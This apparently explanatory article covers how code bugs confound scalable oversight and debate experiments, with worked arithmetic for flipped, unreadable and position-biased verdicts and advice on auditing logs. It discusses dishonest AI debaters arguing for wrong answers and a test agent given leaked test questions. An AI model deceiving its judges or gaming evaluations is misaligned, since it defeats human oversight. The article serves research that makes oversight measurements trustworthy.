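# Implementation bugs as confounds in scalable oversight and debate experiments

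## How an oversight experiment works and where bugs enter

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into methods for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable AI system. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that this feedback must stay accurate as AI systems reach and pass expert level.

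The best-known proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei put forward in 2018. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and decides. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that withstands refutation. To find out whether the second debater adds anything, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time and nobody contradicts it.

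The judge may be a person or another language model. Human judgment is what ultimately matters, but people are slow and expensive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) required over a thousand hours of annotator time for its human judges. Kenton and colleagues used only model judges, which let them make about five million model calls.

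Experimenters use questions with known answers so they can tell when the judge is wrong, although in real use nobody would know the answers. They then make the judge artificially ignorant, most often by giving the debaters a long text that the judge can't see. It is an open question how closely this resembles supervising a superhuman system. Elasky and Nakasako, reviewing earlier experiments, write that debate's advantage disappears once the judge can see everything the debaters see.

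### A comparison from 2024

Khan and colleagues' experiment is dated (their best debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo), but later studies reused its prompts and setup. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and are about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Khan and colleagues kept hard questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and gave the judge two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. In debates, two copies of the same model argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words a turn. A consultant got 300 words a turn, so that the judge would read about the same amount in both cases.

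In the final test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Judge error, the share of verdicts that picked the wrong answer, was 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies. The finding is the ten-point gap between these two arms, or experimental conditions. Neither percentage means much alone, since harder stories or less attentive judges would raise both. The gap was wider with model judges, at 24% for deb

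ates and 46% for consultancies.

Michael and colleagues had already run a version with human debaters and judges. The debaters came mostly from New York University's debate team, and the judges could question them and stop whenever they liked, with a small points penalty for each extra round. Judge error was 16% in debates and 26% in consultancies. The gap disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the humans who argued. Kenton and colleagues used only models. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and had weaker models of varying ability judge arguments by Gemini Pro 1.5. Debate outperformed consultancy on every task, but whether it outperformed asking the judge without any help depended on the task.

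Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, count five debate studies, including these three, that measure success by judge accuracy with consultancy as the baseline. They think this is the wrong measure, because a judge who hears both sides is almost certain to do better than one who half of the time hears only the wrong side. Their objection is to the experimental design, so bug-free code would not answer it. Bugs are a separate and large concern, because a protocol of this kind is a program that calls the debaters repeatedly and then asks the judge for a verdict.

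### One question through the harness

The harness is the software that builds prompts, passes messages between models, reads their replies and scores them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes, for example, a debate on a QuALITY question about why the family in a story is travelling together. The two possible answers are that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets or that they hope to make money.

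**Items and labels.** QuALITY provides four answer options and a key for each question, and code reduces the four options to two. The key can be wrong. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards to grade the keyed answers, the debaters put about 3% on the incorrect side and called another 10% a toss-up. Machine-generated labels can be worse. The 2026 post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that they were often wrong in the datasets tried. Code can also add errors. For their mathematics task, Kenton and colleagues had a model write 32 small programs per problem, ran them, and took as the correct option a program whose output matched the known answer. A comparison that treated 18 and 18.0 as different would label a correct solution wrong.

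**Assignment of sides.** Next the harness decides which debater argues for the missionaries and which answer the judge sees as A. Model judges often favour one answer position regardless of content; Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base always chose A. Kenton and colleagues report, citing private communication with Khan's team, that the correct answer always came first whenever that team judged debates in only one order. A judge that always chose A would then score 100% whatever the debaters said. Khan and colleagues' standard procedure for model judges avoids this problem by judging every debate twice, with the order swapped, but the code has to implement the swap correctly.

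**Debate generation.** Each debater receives the rules, its assigned answer and the transcript so far, and may think in a private scratchpad before it speaks. The code has to strip out the scratchpad, or the judge can read how the dishonest debater plans to lie. Models can also produce faulty text even when the code works correctly. In the family debate, one speech repeats the words "It's not big, but" dozens of times, and it went into the transcript anyway.

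**Tools for the judge.** In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters put quotations between tags, and code looks each one up in the story and marks it verified or unverified. The judge has instructions to trust only the verified ones. If the lookup failed on a curly apostrophe or a line break, it would mark a true quotation as unverified. This would probably hurt the honest debater more, because the honest case relies more on the text. The tag's name can also affect what debaters quote. When Kenton and colleagues asked for a "quote", their models tended to choose lines of dialogue, and they quoted nothing from articles with no characters, so the team renamed the tag "passage".

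**The judge's prompt.** The harness then assembles the question, the two answers, the transcript and the instructions, and shows them on a screen if the judge is a person. A bug at this stage can leak information about which answer is correct. In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the platform held back both speeches until both were submitted. Posting each speech on arrival would have given the judge a clue, separate from the arguments, about which debater was dishonest.

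Code must turn the judge's reply into a choice. A parser that takes the first capital A or B it finds will read "A careful reading favours the second answer" as a vote for A. The harness needs a rule for replies that contain no choice, though Kenton and colleagues found these rare. Human judges can also enter the wrong choice. In about 4% of the wrong debate verdicts in Khan and colleagues' test, the judge's written explanation pointed to the other answer.

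The harness then scores the judge's choice against the answer key. If it showed the answers in swapped order, it has to swap the key as well. If it swaps the answers on half the questions but never swaps the key, a judge who is right 88% of the time in either order scores 88% on the unswapped half and 12% on the swapped half, which averages to 50%. Any other judge who is equally accurate in both orders would also average 50%. Somebody would notice if this happened in every arm, but in one arm it could be mistaken for a protocol that doesn't work.

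**Aggregation.** The last step is to average the judges' accuracy. Consultancy needs care here, because accuracy depends on whether the consultant is lying. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. If a random draw split the two cases 60 to 40 and the code pooled them, accuracy would shift by 1.3 points from its value under an even split, even if everyone behaved the same. Khan and colleagues had uneven splits for individual judges and questions, so they averaged each case separately and then took the midpoint.

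### When a bug becomes a confound

An implementation bug is an error that makes the harness or training code depart from the protocol. A confound is anything besides the factor under study that differs between conditions and changes the outcome. An experiment can have either without the other. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy arm in June, and the set of debaters changed over those months, so the arms may differ in who took part and how practised they were. They disclose this possible confound and add partial controls, but it didn't come from a bug. A parser that misread one verdict in fifty at random in every arm would be a bug but not a confound, because it would shrink every gap a little without favouring any arm.

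A bug confounds the comparison when it affects one arm more than another. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, documents a case from his own work. It isn't a debate study, but it has a similar setup, in which a model judge sees a faithful answer and a false one and has to choose the faithful one. To compare languages, Ballı took the English pairs from a public benchmark and had a model, DeepSeek, write the answers for the Turkish pairs. His code sent both judging and writing calls through one function with a five-token limit. That was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's false answers off after a few words.

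One of the judges, a model called GLM, then chose the faithful answer 96% of the time in English and about 64% in Turkish. An item's language also determined whether its false answer was complete or cut off, so the comparison could not show whether the 32-point gap came from the language or the truncation. Raising the sample from 50 items to 500 only narrowed the error bars around the wrong conclusion, that GLM was weaker in Turkish. When Ballı gave the writing calls a limit of 300 tokens, on the same source passages, the gap disappeared. This is one author's account of one pipeline, so it can't show how common such faults are. But he ran the broken and repaired pipelines side by side, which makes it convincing evidence that a single shared setting can create a large spurious effect.

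### Why these experiments are exposed

Many of the effects are small. Arnesen and colleagues report that training a model to win debates raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. Even a ten-point gap can hang by a thread when the sample is modest. Michael and colleagues' percentages work out at about 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies. An ordinary test of two proportions on those counts gives p = 0.04, the value they report, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Change a single debate verdict from right to wrong and p becomes 0.06, on the other side of the customary 0.05. A bug would not need to touch many transcripts to matter there. (Khan and colleagues' 22-point gap with model judges is much sturdier against stray errors, though a bug confined to one arm could still move it.)

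The treatment arm also tends to run more code. An unaided judge needs one prompt and one reply. In Khan and colleagues' strongest setting, a three-round debate needs 16 drafts for each of six speeches, or 96 in all, plus a model to pick the most persuasive draft of each speech, a word-count filter and a check on every quotation. Bugs in these steps can't affect the unaided arm, which doesn't run them. Consultancy adds its own steps, such as a model that asks questions in place of the human judge. In the Selvarath study of 2026, the extra code was an oracle, a model that holds the source text and answers the judge's factual queries. According to Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, the harness garbled nearly all of the queries and recorded every "not addressed" answer as "no". These errors could hurt only judges who had queries available.

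Language models do strange things even when the code is correct, so a strange result doesn't make people suspect a bug. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges caught an AI consultant more often when it lied than they believed it when it told the truth, which is odd. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. That is plausible, and nothing in the paper points to a bug. But code that mixed up the honest and dishonest consultancies could produce the same kind of table, and a reader who has only the table cannot tell whether the cause was the model or the code. The first write-up of the Selvarath pilot, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, mentions an oracle that answered "no" on a point where the text was silent, and treats this as a matter of experimental design because nobody had yet found the miscoding.

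## How an error in code changes a measured effect

The easiest bug to analyse is one that records the opposite of the judge's choice on a random share of questions. Its effect on the reported error rate can be calculated by counting, and depends on how often the judge was actually wrong.

### Flipped verdicts

Call the true judge error p and the chance that the bug flips a verdict f. The reported errors then come from two places. Some verdicts were wrong and escaped the bug, a share of p(1 − f). Others were right until the bug flipped them, a share of (1 − p)f. Adding the two gives

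reported error = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p).

Randomly flipping verdicts moves a judge's measured error rate towards 50%, raising it if the true rate is below 50% and lowering it if the true rate is above. Among judges who do better than chance, the most accurate are affected most. If 5% of verdicts are flipped, a judge who is wrong 10% of the time appears to be wrong 14% of the time, while one who is wrong 40% of the time appears to be wrong 41% of the time.

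A study reports a difference between two arms, so the formula applies twice. With T for the treatment arm and C for the control arm,

reported difference = (pT − pC) + fT(1 − 2pT) − fC(1 − 2pC).

If the bug is equally common in both arms, the terms combine into

reported difference = (1 − 2f)(pT − pC).

A bug that flips the same fraction f of verdicts in every condition shrinks the true difference between conditions. At f = 5%, a ten-point gap becomes nine points. At f = 50% the gap disappears, which is what happens when a harness swaps the answers on half the questions and never swaps the key. Above 50% the gap changes sign. A smaller gap is also harder to detect. Khan and colleagues reported error rates of 12% and 22% for human judges. If those were the true rates and a bug flipped 5% of verdicts in both conditions, the study would report 15.8% and 24.8%, and the experimenters would need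 about 40% more verdicts for the same chance of detecting the gap.

Epidemiologists, who often have to work with faulty diagnoses, distinguish two kinds of error. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), calls an error non-differential when it is equally likely in the groups under comparison, and differential when it isn't. Non-differential error usually biases a result towards no effect. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, which deals with clinical trials, adds that the misclassification must also be independent of other errors.

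Differential error is more dangerous because it can produce a measured effect where none exists. If the true error rate p is the same in both arms, and bugs flip a fraction fT of verdicts in the treatment arm and fC in the control arm, the reported difference is (fT − fC)(1 − 2p). In an invented example, the judge is wrong 10% of the time in both arms, and a bug flips 5% of verdicts in the treatment arm only. The study then reports that the treatment raised judge error by 4 percentage points. The direction of the false effect depends on which arm has the bug. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found a similar pattern in simulations, where the estimated odds ratio was about 9% too high when the test missed more infections among the unvaccinated and about 4% too low when it missed more among the vaccinated.

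The formula also works backwards, to show how many flips it would take to produce a given gap. In the Selvarath pilot, the larger judge picked the wrong side 1.9% of the time with no queries and 9.4% with two, according to *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*. Random flips alone would have to hit 7.8% of the two-query verdicts, or about one in thirteen, to produce that. For Khan and colleagues' ten-point gap the figure is 13% of consultancy verdicts. (The Selvarath bugs didn't flip verdicts at random, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

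Judges in most of these experiments are right more than half the time, so random corruption in one arm almost always makes the judges in that arm look less accurate. A claim that an extra tool makes judges worse therefore deserves more suspicion than a claim that it helps, at least when the tool comes with extra code.

Real parsers rarely err equally in both directions. Let a be the chance that the code records a right verdict as wrong, and b the chance that it records a wrong verdict as right. If the true error is p, the reported error is a + p(1 − a − b). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for accuracy and calls it the classical misclassification relationship. At a true error of 10%, there are nine right verdicts for every wrong one, so a change in a shifts the reported error nine times as much as an equal change in b.

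If the flip rate f is known, the true error is p = (reported − f)/(1 − 2f). Each arm needs its own f, because a shared correction can make the comparison worse. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a model graded two other models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. The first model was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader was much less reliable on its answers, and the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. These errors came from a model grader rather than broken code, but the arithmetic is the same.

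### Unreadable verdicts

Sometimes the harness can't find a choice in the judge's reply. One common rule is to count such replies as wrong. If a share u of replies is unreadable, regardless of whether the judge was right, the reported error is

u + (1 − u)p = p + u(1 − p).

If the code scores unreadable replies as wrong, and 3% of replies in one arm are unreadable, that arm's measured error rises by 2.7 percentage points from a true rate of 10%. On average, scoring a reply as wrong raises measured error more than flipping its verdict, because flipping also turns some wrong verdicts into right ones.

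The alternative is to drop unreadable replies, which gives the correct answer if they are a random sample, but often they aren't. For example, a judge might exceed its word limit on the questions that confuse it. The table uses an invented arm of 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are truly wrong and 30 are unreadable.

| What the 30 unreadable verdicts would have been | Counted as wrong | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
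| 27 right, 3 wrong (a random sample) | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| All right | 13.0% | 10.3% |
| All wrong | 10.0% | 7.2% |

In the last row, dropping unreadable replies lowers the error rate by 2.8 points, while counting them as wrong happens to give the correct figure. If the other arm has no unreadable replies, either rule can produce a gap of nearly three points without any true effect. Dropping replies also leaves the two arms with different sets of questions. Removing a question from both arms whenever either reply is unreadable fixes this mismatch, but the result then covers only questions with readable replies in both arms.

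Researchers can bound the error rate without knowing why some replies were unreadable. Suppose a study has 970 readable verdicts, 97 of them wrong, and 30 unreadable ones. The error rate over all 1,000 is between 9.7%, if every unreadable verdict was right, and 12.7%, if every one was wrong. The width of that range equals the share of unreadable verdicts. A result that holds at both ends doesn't depend on how the unreadable verdicts are scored.

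In the second phase of the Selvarath study, the main finding was that two oracle queries raised judge error. This effect had the same direction whether the analysis counted invalid verdicts as wrong or dropped them. Manifund reports that the choice did affect a secondary comparison, about how the evidence was packaged, which was positive under the first rule and inconclusive under the second.

How to score a reply that the parser couldn't read also depends on what the study is meant to measure. If the reply contains a clear choice that the parser missed, somebody should recover it. If the judge never made a choice, counting the reply as a failure of oversight is defensible. The rule needs to be the same in every arm, and preferably fixed before anyone sees the results.

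### Answer position

If the correct answer always comes first, a judge that favors the first answer looks more accurate than it is. This can also distort a comparison between two arms, because the error may not help both equally.

Let s be the number of points by which first place lowers the error, compared with an even mix of both orders. The reported difference is

(pT − sT) − (pC − sC) = (pT − pC) − (sT − sC).

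The help cancels only if s is the same in both arms. If the true error is 20% in both, but s is 10 points in the control arm and 5 in the treatment arm, the study reports errors of 10% and 15%, and a treatment that did nothing appears harmful. (These numbers are invented.)

A treatment that works will usually change s, even if the judge's habits stay the same. Suppose a judge works out the answer on a share k of questions and guesses on the rest, picking the first answer with probability h. If each answer order is used equally often, half the guesses are wrong, so the true error is (1 − k)/2. If the correct answer always comes first, the judge errs only when it guesses and picks the second, so the reported error is (1 − k)(1 − h). Every difference in error between arms is therefore multiplied by 2(1 − h). For example, if h is 80% and the treatment raises k from 60% to 80%, the true error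 falls from 20% to 10%, but the reported error falls from 8% to 4%. If the correct answer always came second, the reported error would fall from 32% to 16%.

Actual judges are more complicated, but the evidence also suggests that s varies. Kenton and colleagues found more position bias in debate than in their other protocols. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, found about three times as much position bias when judges compared answers for relevance as when they compared them for naturalness, and more in English than in Hindi. *DIAL* (2026) cites earlier work in which sensitivity to order varied with the difficulty of the comparison, which a debate or an oracle is supposed to change.

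*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) added bias manipulations to most of its debates. Over all debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without a manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. The experiment balanced speaking order, so order did not distort its own comparison. But if the true side had always spoken first, accuracy would have been 12 points higher without a manipulation than over all debates. If it had always spoken second, accuracy would have been 9 points lower. Averaged over both orders, accuracy was 53.5% without a manipulation and 52% over all debates. Only 72 debates lacked a manipulation, so the exact figures are uncertain.

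The remedy is to balance the order. Kenton and colleagues found that assigning the order at random was enough, and that judging every question in both orders reduced the variance without changing the average. The plan in the Selvarath study was to mirror the sides in the second phase, but that step was never run.

### Kinds of fault and their traces

The formulas for flips and unreadable replies cover errors in reading a verdict. Other bugs change what the judge or the debaters see, and no single formula predicts their effect on the result. These bugs tend to leave different traces in the logs, so it helps to sort them by what they damage.

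Some bugs alter the information that reaches the judge, as when the Selvarath harness turned "not addressed" into "no". The judge then reasons sensibly from false premises. Error usually rises, though a bug that happened to favour the truth would lower it, and only the arms that use the faulty channel are affected. Unlike random flips, these bugs can push error above 50%, because they can mislead the judge consistently. The verdicts look normal. The signs of the bug are a mismatch between the raw reply in one log and the text in the judge's next prompt, or a category of reply that the protocol allows but the judge never receives.

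**Truncation** occurs when a limit cuts off a speech, an answer or the judge's own context. Losing evidence usually pushes a judge towards guessing, but truncation can have other effects. In Ballı's study, a judge did worse when a shared token limit cut off false answers, although this might have been expected to make them easier to reject. In about 12% of the faulty items, the false answer was a word-for-word copy of the true one, so no choice was correct.

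The same fault also distorted a real preference. Ballı measured whether judges favoured an answer with a bullet point in front of it. One judge's preferred format depended on the length of the answer. Turkish and English had looked alike on this measure because the correct answers in both sets averaged about two words.

Truncation can also look like a dose effect. In the Selvarath pilot, the smaller judge always ran out of context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) when it tried to ask many questions. A limit like that does more damage as the query budget grows, so the tool can look worse the more the judge uses it. Signs of truncation are many texts that stop at the same length, often in mid-sentence, or one condition with far shorter texts than the rest.

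If the code that parses the judge's verdict misreads replies at random, it moves the measured error rate towards 50%. A parser that defaults to "A" when it can't read a reply has the same effect if A is correct half of the time, but moves the error rate towards zero if A is always correct. The distortion is larger in arms where replies are longer or more hesitant. When a verdict is misread, the recorded choice will disagree with the judge's written reasoning. The share of unreadable replies may also differ between arms.

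If the key recording which side has the correct answer is reversed throughout an arm, an error rate of p is measured as 1 − p, and better judges get worse scores. Accuracy well below 50% is a reason to check the key, although a persuasive debater arguing for the wrong answer can also cause it. Reversing the key on only some questions has the same effect as flipping some of the labels. If the key is correct but the sides are not balanced, the judge's preference for one position biases the result. Counting how often the correct answer came first will reveal this.

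**Information leaking between debaters.** Manifund reports that each debater in the Selvarath pilot knew the opponent's case in advance. It is hard to guess which debater this helps, because the honest one can prepare a rebuttal and the dishonest one can avoid the opponent's points. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates with simultaneous turns and debates in which the second speaker saw the first speech of the round. This hints that a small leak may not matter much, but the leak in the pilot was larger because it revealed the whole case.

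If two arms judge the same transcripts, the leak affects both and may partly cancel, but the result then applies to debates between unusually well-informed opponents. It won't cancel in a comparison with consultancy, which has no opponent to learn about. A speech that answers a point nobody has made yet is a sign of the leak. The sample round in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* may contain one. The honest debater's speech, printed first, rebuts the charge of "costly emergency development of an inferior substitute technology", a phrase from the opponent's assigned answer. But the post gives no round number, so the phrase could have come from an earlier speech.

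To save money, a harness often caches model replies and reuses them for repeated requests. If the cache key omits a setting, a corrected run can silently receive replies from the faulty run. This pulls the new result towards the old one and makes the bug look harmless. Ballı's cache identified replies by judge and prompt, so changing only the token limit would not have triggered a new call. He gave the corrected generation calls a new prefix to keep them separate. Reuse can also make error bars too narrow, because copies of one reply are counted as independent repeats. Signs of reuse include identical replies from a model whose output should vary and replies dated before the fix.

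A model can also change while its name stays the same, because providers let a general name point to whichever version is current. If one arm ran before the switch and another after it, the comparison is partly between two models. The resulting error has no typical direction, but it can be large. In *BayesJudge* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position preference, while Claude-Haiku-4.5 overwhelmingly favoured the second answer when its verdict depended on the order. A switch appears as a jump in the results at a particular date instead of at a boundary between conditions. Ballı checked the version behind each name and reports that neither changed during his study.

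### Why a larger sample does not help

A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary if the experimenters repeated the same procedure with new questions or new verdicts. A bug is part of that procedure, so the interval doesn't reflect the bias it causes. In epidemiology, according to the EFSA guidance, systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study.

In the invented case from before, both arms have a true error rate of 10%, and 5% of verdicts in the treatment arm are flipped. The true difference is zero, but the measured difference will be about 4 points at any sample size. A larger sample only narrows the interval around that false effect. With 200 verdicts per arm, a typical 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 10.4 points, which includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000, it runs from 2.0 to 6.0, and the false effect is statistically significant.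 With 20,000, it runs from 3.4 to 4.6.

Fiedler's biology comparison shows the same thing with real data. The 95% interval for the raw difference ran from −17.3 to −7.9 points, but the true difference was +4.8. For the same reason, replication doesn't expose the error when the second team runs the first team's harness. A larger sample can even make the error less likely to be found, since people are less inclined to check the logs of an experiment with a narrow interval and a very small p-value.

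## Finding bugs before believing a result

Ballı's false gap between Turkish and English persisted through several tests that researchers usually find reassuring. He describes them roughly in the order he ran them, which shows why each one failed to reveal the bug and made the gap look more real.

The gap first appeared in 50 Turkish items, where GLM chose the faithful answer 54% of the time. With 500 items, the figure was 64% (95% confidence interval 60% to 68%). Gemini and DeepSeek scored 99% and 85% on the same items. That ranking matched separate measurements of how well the three models handled Turkish, so the result seemed stable and plausible.

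He then looked for a mechanism. Models often handle a language worse when they break it into many small tokens, but GLM broke Turkish into the fewest tokens of the three models, which counted against that explanation. A better explanation was the training text, which technical reports on the GLM family described as mostly Chinese and English.

Ballı then ran a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote a second set of Turkish items, keeping the judges and the task the same. GLM scored 61% on 200 of DeepSeek's items and 100% on Gemini's. The experiment correctly showed that the problem came from the writer, not the language. But Gemini's writing calls ran through separate code without the five-token limit, so changing the writer also removed the bug. Ballı concluded that GLM had a specific problem with DeepSeek's answers and made this his central result.

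The third part of his explanation came closest to the truth. He noticed that DeepSeek's Turkish answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. He had measured the main symptom of the bug, but he took it for a fact about DeepSeek. He reasoned that very short answers give a judge little to work with, which should reduce the weakest judge's performance most. This theory fit the results, because GLM was the weakest judge and its performance had dropped most.

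Then he read about twenty of the items. Most of the false answers were just the start of a polite opener, such as "Of course," that broke off. By his figures, 81.0% of items had these openers, 12.2% had word-for-word copies of the right answer, and 6.8% had other fragments, which left no usable false answers. The paper attributes these percentages to his reading, but they can't come from twenty items. They fit an automated audit of all 500. The right answers in this set were also only about two words long, so GLM was often choosing between two very short pieces of text.

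After the repair, 98.8% of the items were usable and GLM scored 100% on 80 of them. The repair also changed the writing prompt to forbid polite openers, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token limit. Still, no prompt could have fitted a full answer into five tokens. A bigger uncertainty is that the methods section defines the 61% score as how often GLM gave the same verdict under two ways of labelling the answers, while the results section treats it as accuracy. On a separate accuracy measure, GLM rose from 84.5% to 99%, so the false effect may have been smaller than the reported 32 points.

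All of this comes from a single-author preprint in which Ballı audits his own pipeline. He has deposited the scripts and the log of about 17,800 model calls, so others can check the audit.

His second result, the distorted preference for bullet points, is less dramatic and probably harder to guard against. The table shows the share of items on which each judge chose the bulleted version of the right answer.

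| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 words or more, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM | 90% | 89% | 65% |

GLM's preference was real but looked stronger on short answers, and DeepSeek's changed direction. The long answers all came from Gemini, so length isn't the only difference between the columns. Ballı also showed the two formats in a fixed order, so a preference for one position could have affected the results. A bug that changes the size of a real effect is easy to miss because the resulting number is still believable.

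### Reading the exact strings

Researchers should first read the exact requests the harness sent and the raw, unparsed replies it received, because the later checks depend on knowing what normal data looks like. A prompt template or a transcript formatted for display may not match what was sent or received.

To check a debate experiment for bugs, researchers can follow one question through each arm and compare every raw reply with the prompt that passes it on. An audit of the Selvarath pilot's code eventually found the miscoded oracle replies, but one such comparison could have shown that the oracle returned "not addressed" and the judge received "no".

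Some bugs don't show up in printed text. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes scripts that added a start-of-text marker to prompts that already had one. To see which of ten models were affected, the researchers compared the token IDs each model received before and after the fix. Seven models received identical input and three had received one extra token, so only those three needed new measurements. For one of them, Mistral, a measured gap fell from 0.079 to 0.044.

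Most studies produce too many transcripts to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others. Besides a random sample, it recommends looking at transcripts of different lengths, runs that hit a limit or produced an error, and cases where a model failed easy tasks but solved harder ones. It also advises reading transcripts before automating the analysis. In its example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few refusals by an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) but missed others that were worded differently.

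A model can search the remaining transcripts, but someone has to check its work. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing the model's labels with human ones and having it cite the passage behind each finding, because models sometimes report content that isn't there. People should also read a sample of the transcripts the model did not flag, or they won't know what it misses.

The best evidence that reading logs helps find bugs comes from tests of AI agents, which use similar harnesses. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine where the expected answer contradicted the stated policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. When those tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that an agent solved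 in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

That doubling needs careful interpretation because Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty. The correction is sound only if the faults are real, so it matters that they checked each task by hand after a model had flagged it.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) finished evaluating an agent supplied with the TAU-bench test before discovering that the agent's worked examples included actual test questions, and had to drop the results.

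### How many items to read

Suppose a share p of the items in an arm is faulty and somebody reads n of them at random. The chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a chance C of seeing at least one faulty item, the reader needs

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ C, or (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

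| Share of faulty items | Items needed for 99% confidence | Chance that 20 items include a faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 44 | 88% |
| 5% | 90 | 64% |
| 1% | 459 | 18% |

Ballı uses this formula to recommend reading 15 to 20 items per condition. His reference fault rate is 30%, and the rate in his own faulty set was 100%. Debate experiments need larger samples because their effects are small. A bug that flips 5% of the verdicts in one arm can create a false effect of four points, and a sample of 20 would contain no flipped verdicts about 36% of the time. Finding no faults in 20 items rules out only fault rates above about 21%, at 99% confidence.

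The reader can check ninety items per arm without reading ninety full debates, which would come to about 80,000 words at the length of Khan and colleagues' debates. To catch misread verdicts, the reader needs only the judge's final reply and the choice the code recorded, which is a line or two per item. The reader can then look for faults in the speeches by reading a smaller number of whole debates.

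The formula assumes that the reader recognises a fault on sight whenever it appears in the sample. That is reasonable for a sentence that stops halfway, but an oracle's "no" that should have been "not addressed" looks normal unless the original reply is next to it. If the reader recognises only a share r of the faulty items, p in the formula becomes p × r. Finding a fault that affects 10% of items then takes a sample of 90 instead of 44 if the reader spots it half the time, and no sample is large enough if r is zero.

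The sample must also be random within each arm. If a fault affected only one afternoon's calls, the first 90 items in the file might all be clean.

### Lengths and counts

After reading a sample, researchers can use code to measure every item. Plotting the length of each kind of text separately for each arm takes a few minutes and can expose faults that don't show up in the average score.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts from the institute's runs of nine models, each run ten times on each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those were some version of an apology and a refusal. The model had not tried the tasks, so its failures there did not show whether it could do them.

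A length check works better with a rule for acting on it, since Ballı saw the two-word answers and explained them away. The rule could be to read items from any arm with unusual lengths before interpreting its results. Ballı proposes fixing or excluding any condition in which the share of malformed items rises above single digits, but that threshold is too lenient for a study looking for a four-point effect.

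Truncation allows a more direct test, because the harness sets the token limit. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports a truncation bug that got past every automatic check, because it caused no crash and produced only a plausible note that a submission had been rejected. The repaired code raises an error when a reply's token count equals the limit. The harness set no limit for one model provider in that study, so the new check doesn't cover that provider's replies. A debate study could easily have the same imbalance if a check runs in one arm but not in another.

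Visible length can also be misleading when a model reasons before it answers, because the hidden reasoning may count towards the output limit. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), hidden reasoning used up a judge's output limit twice before the researchers fixed the setting. They now check why each reply ended after every run, and report the share of replies truncated in each condition.

These checks qualify one of Ballı's main claims, that when a model writes the false answers, it takes a human reader to tell a faulty one from a merely short one. A human is needed to judge whether a complete answer is actually false. But comparing answer lengths with the five-token limit would probably have flagged nearly all of his faulty items, and searching for identical answers would have found the 12.2% that were copies. Length checks miss any fault that leaves the length unchanged, as when one short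 reply replaces another.

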